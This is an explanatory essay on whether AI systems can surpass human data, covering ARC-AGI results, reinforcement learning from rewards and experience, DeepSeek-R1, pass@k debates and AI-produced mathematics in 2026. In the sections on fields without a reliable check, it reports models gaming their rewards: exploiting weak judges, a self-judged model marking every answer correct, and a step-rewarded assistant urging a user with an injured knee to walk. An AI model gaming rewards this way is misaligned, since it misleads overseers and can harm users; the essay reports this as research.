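In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every task has its own rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow and leave every open shape unchanged.

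A grid has up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, so there are as many as 10⁹⁰⁰ possible answers and guessing is hopeless. The tasks use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects and symmetry, and no language or facts. The official score comes from tasks that the organisers keep private. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people solve a typical task in about 30 seconds.

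In the first competition, in 2020, the best program scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly on the test for years while they improved at almost everything else. In 2024, a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in the task it is about to solve. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% using a very large amount of computing power. The foundation reported that base models still performed poorly on this test in March 2026. The sceptics were largely right that pretraining alone does not equip models for unfamiliar problems, and the improvement came from what developers added to pretraining.

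ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but combines several rules, and people take about five minutes per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning systems ran without an internet connection, so they could not have sent the tasks to a larger model elsewhere.

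*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs that might transform the input into the output. Another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Checking a program against the examples lets the system discard rules that only looked plausible.

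High scores on these puzzles may still partly reflect training on similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The private tasks would still be new, but not very different from those the model had practised. As evidence of training on similar puzzles, the foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

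That trace shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not how much this raised its score. Specialised practice alone can be enough to solve some of the puzzles, since Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call such a model generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-2 therefore measures the ability to find new rules in a familiar type of puzzle, which is more than recall but less than the ability to handle any new kind of problem.

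### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

To keep the games different from one another, the designers wrote a program to solve two games together and compared its length with the combined length of separate programs for each. If the joint program was at least 50% shorter, they judged the games too similar. They also had a program press keys at random for a million steps to make sure that luck alone would not get a player past the introductory level.

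About 500 members of the public tried the games. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of them, meaning that some people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that 9 of 13 players completed one game and only 2 of 12 completed another. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes those who gave up.

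The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did no better, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system with 100% on the public demonstration games. Developers can study those games as long as they like, so the unpublished games are a better test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the unpublished games under the standard conditions and 99.9% under a second set of conditions.

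In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, rather like a player who forgets everything else between turns. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Later results show how much this matters:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
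| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which also allow a fair comparison between companies. But human players kept their memories between moves, so testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions people had. The standard scores alone badly understate how well these models can learn an unfamiliar game.

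With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating machines from people, because a machine might solve a game only after far more trial and error. The model worked out the rules quickly and invented a compact notation for them. In one game, its notes recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or retract them. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added programs for combat and moving guards as it met them.

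Smaller systems can also learn some unfamiliar games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on a single graphics processor. The system tries a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has rejected. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its context and those files.

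These results contradict the strong claim that language models fail whenever a problem is unlike their training data, but they don't show that the models can handle every kind of novelty. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and a player can see the effect of each action immediately. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That test will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of working out rules that a designer has already written.

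## Learning from rewards and experience

A program that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by pressing keys learns from the results of its own actions. Some researchers think AI systems should learn most of what they know this way. If they are right, gaps in human writing matter less, because such systems produce their own data.

### The "era of experience"

The best-known statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Both specialise in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Silver led this research at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They accept much of the sceptical argument. They think imitating people can produce competence at many tasks, but probably not superhuman intelligence across many important ones. In their view, developers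 have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs also lie beyond current human understanding, so no human data contains them.

Unlike the sceptics, Silver and Sutton conclude that systems should generate better data through experience. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, which lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. They expect any fixed method of producing synthetic data to fall behind as systems improve, but data from experience to keep up because a stronger system attempts harder tasks.

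They expect agents that learn from experience to have four features:

- An agent will learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and diet and adapt its advice.
- It will act and observe through more than dialogue, for instance by running code, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.
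- Its rewards will come from the measured results of its actions.
- It will plan by predicting those results, and it may reason in ways unlike human thought.

The third feature matters most for the dispute about human data. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is measuring a result. Both give human feedback, but only the expert's kind limits the system to what experts already appreciate. If a recipe looks wrong but tastes wonderful, the expert would give it a low score even though the person eating the cake would give it a high one.

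Silver and Sutton defend the fourth feature with a thought experiment about an agent trained on the human reasoning of its day. Five thousand years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, but a system that learned only from their words would have kept reasoning the same way.

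Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning had its great successes in simulators, on closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and did not extend to open-ended problems. Language models trained on human data can handle open-ended problems, but they lost reinforcement learning's ability to discover new knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton predict that the next systems will combine that ability with the generality of language models.

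### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the board-game program, is the clearest case of superhuman skill acquired without human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

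1. The program looks ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which continuations to explore. The moves it explores most receive the highest values in a new set of probabilities, π.
2. It picks a move according to π and plays on, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
3. It adjusts the network to bring v closer to z, and p closer to π.
4. It plays new games with the adjusted network.

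Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The second part is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, so AlphaZero also learns by imitation. A language model in pretraining imitates people, while AlphaZero's network imitates the moves it chooses after looking ahead, which are usually better than its first guesses. Once the network has learned those moves, looking ahead with the improved network yields better ones still, so imitation doesn't limit it to a fixed level of play.

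AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 specialised processors. In a 100-game match, the finished version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have become very good at picking the moves worth examining. During training, it discovered all 12 openings that people play most often.

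Known rules and a clear score made this possible. The rules serve as a perfect simulator, so the program can test moves without risk and play as many games as the computers can run. The score is exact, so the program can't raise it by fooling a judge. The opponent is always equally strong, which keeps the games informative, and even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, which gives the program something to learn from at the start. Few jobs have all of these advantages.

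### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings this kind of trial and error to language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with a chain of thought. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

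Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

It makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable, in proportion to the size of A, then moves on to new questions.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets

(1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73

and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Now suppose the model has only two methods for this problem, and uses the one that works with probability p. In a simple version of the update with a very large step, each round adds √(p(1 − p)) to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The probability of using the working method then rises from 25% to 34%, 45%, 58% and 69% over four rounds. Real training takes much smaller steps over many thousands of questions.

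The check applies only to the final result, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. If a correct answer contains a pointless digression, the update reinforces the digression too. But across many attempts, such digressions also appear in wrong answers, so this reinforcement tends to cancel out.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. It can therefore learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. The chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

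1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 99% for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, 15% for one it solves once in 100 attempts, and 0.16% for one it solves once in 10,000.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

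R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward either habit directly. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

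### New abilities or more reliable ones

Training of this kind might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it. Or it might only make the model choose more often a solution that it could already produce. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

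Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers sample G answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(G − c, k)/C(G, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten answers of which two are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 (the average success rate on a single attempt) has risen from 5% to 72%, but its pass@128 (the expected share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts) has fallen from nearly 100% to 80%.

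Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). Most of the models they tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve almost every competition problem that their trained versions could.

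A model with enough attempts will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school word problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of thought was valid. The results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. The trained models give less varied answers, which could also explain the result, but raising their temperature to restore the variety did not close the gap.

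With distillation, by contrast, a small model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can extend a model's abilities, but that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly draws on abilities the base model already has. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and all left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. By this measure, the base models had a lot of ability that training had not yet made reliable.

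Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and some of their evidence is thin. To show that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, but only for two problems.

The distinction between ability and reliability also breaks down on long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right 10% of the time will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Training that raises the rate from 10% to 90% has only made existing skills more reliable, but in practice the model can now do a task it could not do before. A high pass@k is useful only where something can pick out the correct attempt, so 128 diagnoses that include the right one are of little help to a patient who cannot tell which it is.

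*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then. One theoretical result is that standard training can never reach an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability. This rules out almost nothing, since a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. In practice, training is limited because an answer too rare to appear among the samples earns no reward.

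Longer training can push this limit back. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2025 study ProRL found that the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike the training problems, but levelled off on others. Another 2025 study found that training can at first favour solutions that are already common, and later raise the probability of rare successful ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a reply to Yue and colleagues, attributes such gains to a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems. A curriculum might help by increasing the share of groups that the model can learn from. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it can learn from about one group in 625. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 5%, it can learn from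 more than half the groups.

A rise in scores does not by itself show that a model has learned anything new. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved even when rewards were random or depended only on the answer's format. The training in those cases must have strengthened tendencies the base model already had. Short training runs on small models seem to do mostly this, while longer runs sometimes teach the model something new.

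AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can improve a system beyond its starting level, because its first network played at random. But a chess player chooses among a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, thousands of times in one answer. Blind search cannot work with so many possible answers, so reinforcement learning has to start with a model that already favors promising ones, which it learns to do from human text.

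### What people still supply

R1-Zero started from a base model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The company notes that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's tendency to check its own work may therefore have come partly from the base model's training data.

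The problems came largely from people as well. DeepSeek's collection for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by programs. Many programming problems had no public tests, so the developers asked an earlier model to write some. They discarded tests that rejected correct human solutions and kept tests that caught mistakes in incorrect ones.

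Yang and colleagues propose a ladder with five levels, according to what people must keep supplying while a model learns.

| Level | Source of rewards and tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People supply an answer, a test or a judgement for every task. | Mathematics problems with known answers |
| L1 | A reusable judge, such as a reward model, applies human criteria to many answers. | The reward model in RLHF |
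| L2 | Rewards come from agreement among the model's answers, from existing texts or from results such as a proof checker's verdict. People still supply the tasks. | Training a model on its own most common answer |
| L3 | Programs generate new tasks and environments during training, within goals that people set. | Agent World Model, which builds software environments and tasks for agents |
| L4 | The model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. People set the goals and safety limits and carry out independent checks. | No complete example yet |

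The ladder measures independence from people, not capability. Yang and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1 under the lowest level because each of its mathematics problems needs a reference answer, even though a program marks the results. Systems that approach L4 still depend on fixed programming languages, game rules or goals that somebody chose.

Sceptics are right that every such system still depends on human work, but a model can outperform people on a test that people wrote. People wrote the rules of chess, for example, and those rules identify a checkmate even when no grandmaster would have found the move. Where such checks exist, a model can therefore exceed Forethought's human-quality ceiling. The dependence on human work limits how many fields a model can learn in this way more than how well it can perform in each, because every new field needs its own tasks and checks.

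### Problems that models set themselves

Self-play removes the need for human problems in games, and researchers have tried to extend it to reasoning. In a system called Absolute Zero Reasoner, one language model both proposes programming tasks and solves them, while a program that runs Python code checks the tasks and the solutions. Rewarding the proposer whenever the solver fails would encourage impossible tasks, and rewarding it whenever the solver succeeds would encourage trivial ones. Yang and colleagues describe a reward that avoids both problems:

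R = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. A task that it solves half the time earns the proposer 0.25, one that it solves 10% of the time earns 0.09, and a task that it always or never solves earns nothing. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks to keep earning the reward.

SPIRAL trains a model by having it play two-player language games against improving copies of itself. The training carried over to other tasks, which suggests that self-play can build somewhat general reasoning skills.

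Some systems that learn this way have no outside check, such as an answer key. They treat the model's most common answer as correct, so they reinforce any mistake it usually makes. Yang and colleagues report that such training can improve a model's performance at first and then make it collapse. In one experiment, a model was trained to judge answers using only its own majority votes, and its errors accumulated until it marked every answer correct. The researchers limited this problem by testing the judge on questions with known answers.

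Self-generated problems also tend to repeat ideas the model has already mastered. SPICE, a system in which the same model writes and solves the questions, counters this by basing the questions on documents. This introduces new subjects, but they again come from human writing.

### Fields without a reliable check

DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from R1's training problems because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. Automatic checking is much harder in writing, legal advice or management, where several answers may be good and experts disagree about which is best.

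One response is to train a model to do the checking. For a later system, DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek trained a verifier to assess whether proofs written in ordinary language are correct, complete and rigorous. Other developers have a model score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. The medical system Baichuan-M2 combines a simulated patient with a program that writes rubrics, so the model can practise whole consultations.

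A model under training will exploit any weakness in its judge. Yang and colleagues cite judges that gave high scores to answers containing only punctuation or stock phrases that introduce reasoning. A judge that accepts wrong answers generally does more damage than one that rejects right ones, because training then makes the wrong answers more common. DeepSeek used its model-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage because it found that longer use risked this kind of exploitation. It calls reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check an open challenge.

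Silver and Sutton would replace the judge with measurements of results. If a user asked an assistant to improve their fitness, a network would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Measurements can mislead too. An assistant rewarded for daily steps could encourage someone to walk more when they need to rest an injured knee. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward when users report dissatisfaction, but they do not claim this will always work.

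Measured results also take time. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Kyle Cranmer says he expects reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are fast and practically free, as in board games, but objects that physical experiments always take time and money. AlphaZero trained on nearly 2.9 billion positions in each game. A laboratory making one measurement a minute would need more than 5,000 years to make that many.

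Some mistakes are also too damaging to make even once. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, another physicist on the same panel, gave the example of the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a wrong setting could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid large ones. He and Sutton similarly concede in their essay that a new drug would still need real-world trials, and that such delays may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

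Simulators can replace some physical experiments, but only where people understand the system well enough to simulate it accurately. Otherwise the model may learn to exploit errors in the simulator.

### How far the training transfers

If practice in fields where answers can be checked improved reasoning everywhere, the lack of checks elsewhere would matter less. DeepSeek partly tested this by measuring its R1 model at several stages of training. One stage of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, raised the model's AIME score from 59% to 74%. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, its score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test, it fell from 77.0 to 73.2. By the end of training, after DeepSeek had added general examples and rewards based on preferences, the model scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval and 92.3 on Arena-Hard.

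Other research suggests that reinforcement learning on one kind of task can improve performance on others, but only to a limited extent. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. They also cite evidence that the reasoning it teaches helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers can be checked. In the LittleLearner experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully help models with subjects missing from their pretraining data. Developers who want a broadly capable system therefore have to train it on many kinds of tasks.

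### Starting without human data

Silver has since set out to remove the human starting point altogether. Harris reports that Silver said in his 2025 talk that giving a system existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. According to a later Fortune article, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

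Huang and Lin of the investment firm Sequoia write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover all knowledge through its own experience, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs". It would use no pretraining or imitation, which makes the plan more radical than the 2025 essay's proposal to build on existing systems. Sequoia has a financial interest in the company, and the size of the investment is evidence that investors are confident, not that the method works.

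Simple arithmetic shows how difficult it is to learn from rewards. A network that picks at random from 100,000 tokens will produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A pass-or-fail check conveys at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt, and far less when success is very rare. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the average is about 0.0015 bits per attempt. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model something to learn from at nearly every token.

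A learner that starts from nothing therefore needs environments in which clumsy early behaviour earns some reward and each skill makes the next one easier to learn. Self-play creates such a sequence in chess. Nobody has shown how to create a sequence that leads from moving a limb to proving a theorem, although evolution and childhood together produced something like it in people. If Ineffable succeeds, its system will have used no human data, so the sceptics' arguments about the limits of that data will not apply to it. Failure would suggest that machines need human knowledge to get started, but they might still go beyond it, as AlphaProof went beyond the proofs it learned from.

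## New discoveries and paid work by AI systems

In 2023, Cunningham could not find a clear case of a language model reliably answering a question that no human could. By late 2026 there were hundreds of such cases, mostly open problems in mathematics. These cases test the claim that models cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, although people contributed to all of them, to widely varying degrees.

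### The October 2026 release

As recently as 2025, AI contributions to research mathematics were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of the problems, matched them on 36 and did worse on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

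In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of the results in Lean, a programming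 language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

### Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms

One of the October results is a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). Other improvements followed.

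| Year | Method | Steps, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| | School method | n² |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n |
| 2021 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n |
| 2026 | OpenAI's model | n (log n)^(1 − ε), with ε = 2^(−182) |

The methods since 1971 treat a number as a list of digits. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, they first find the sum of the digit products for each decimal place, without carrying. This gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, where 16, for example, is 1 × 6 + 2 × 5. Carrying then turns the list into 7,006,652. Computing the sums directly takes 16 digit products, or n² for two n-digit numbers.

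The discrete Fourier transform offers a shortcut. It turns a list of N numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on into another list of the same length:

X_k = Σ x_j ω^(jk)

The sum runs over j, and ω is a number whose Nth power, but no lower positive power, equals 1. A program can get the sums for all the decimal places by transforming both lists of digits, multiplying the results entry by entry and reversing the transform. With lists of eight entries this takes eight products instead of 16, and the advantage grows with the length of the numbers. Most of the remaining work is in the transforms. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, computes a transform in about log₂ N rounds that each process all N values, so it takes about N log N operations.

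David Harvey, who developed the 2021 method with Joris van der Hoeven, responded to the new result two weeks after its release. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible. He adds that this result, unlike most of the others in the release, was not expected to be true.

The new algorithm builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's. The cryptocurrency developer vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains its main steps:

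1. Choose a list whose length is a product of different primes, and arrange it as a box with one dimension for each prime. Fifteen numbers, for example, form a grid of 3 by 5. Transforming along each dimension gives the transform of the whole list.
2. Break these smaller transforms into steps that combine two values, using methods that people had published long before, and carry out the steps along many dimensions at the same time. Steps along k dimensions together form a Walsh transform, which takes 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines them in pairs along each direction.
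3. Compute a huge batch of Walsh transforms together. By adding and subtracting partly transformed cubes, the algorithm shares a little work between them.

The saving comes from the last step and is extremely small. According to the formula, ignoring constants, the work halves only when log n reaches 2 to the power of 2^182, and 2^182 is about 6 × 10⁵⁴. No computer will ever multiply numbers that long. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because it grows without limit. In 2007, by contrast, Martin Fürer improved on the 1971 method by a factor smaller than log log n. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the ideas behind them would find some.

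On 24 November OpenAI released a much stronger theorem about the Fourier transform itself. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the setting as a circuit in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. According to the theorem, any such circuit for N samples needs at least a constant times N √(log N) gates, and N (log N)^(1/2 + δ) gates are enough for any δ above zero. Leaving constants aside, the possible gain over the FFT is a factor of √(log₂ N), or only about 4.5 for a million samples.

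Coin tossing helps explain why a square root appears. A Walsh transform is a product of many operators that each multiply by +1 or −1, and the product's sign depends only on how many factors are negative. With 100 random signs, like 100 coin tosses, the number of negatives falls between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. A polynomial needs a degree of at most 30 to be right for those 31 numbers, but may need a degree of 100 to be right for every number from 0 to 100. OpenAI's construction similarly uses a low-degree polynomial that is right in almost every position, then repairs the few positions where it fails.

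The lower bound was perhaps the greater surprise, because earlier proofs that the transform needs N log N operations had all restricted the circuit, for instance by limiting the size of its constants. Without such restrictions, nobody since the 1970s had shown that any explicit operation of this type needs more than a constant times N gates.

OpenAI also proved the theorem in Lean. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. The checker accepted it and rejected a version in which Ikesan had deliberately changed the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3. The Lean proof covers the Fourier transform but not the October method for multiplying integers. Harvey spent two weeks questioning Claude Fable 5.1 to try to understand that method. He found the result plausible but had checked few of the details.

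People supplied the question, the 2021 algorithm and most of the tools. Josh Alman and Kevin Rao had also already found a small improvement for the Walsh transform in 2023. The model found the combination that beat n log n, apparently with little guidance, since OpenAI obtained most of the October results from a single prompt each.

Imitation cannot remove errors that everyone shares, and this case involved such an error. A model that only averaged expert opinion would have answered that n log n was the best possible. Experts were also wrong about matrix multiplication, where the work for two n × n grids of numbers grows as n^ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that ω was 2, but OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4. Human ability therefore does not cap a model's ability in mathematics. A sceptic can still argue that predicting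 human text would never have produced these results by itself, because developers also train such models on rewards.

The methods also seem new, rather than a rearrangement of familiar ones. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, told Aaronson that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code".

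### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,627, while the true number is 78,498, an error of 129. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 here. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the function

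ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which he extended to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every zero of this function on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2.

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Anthropic, the attempt raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that the work involved 60 agents and about 650 failed ideas, and that people offered little beyond encouragement. Claude built on decades of published research, but because such research rarely records failed attempts, Claude had to make its own.

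On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts, and quotes a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The argument starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then worked out much of the argument in a branch of number theory that Alpöge had not mastered.

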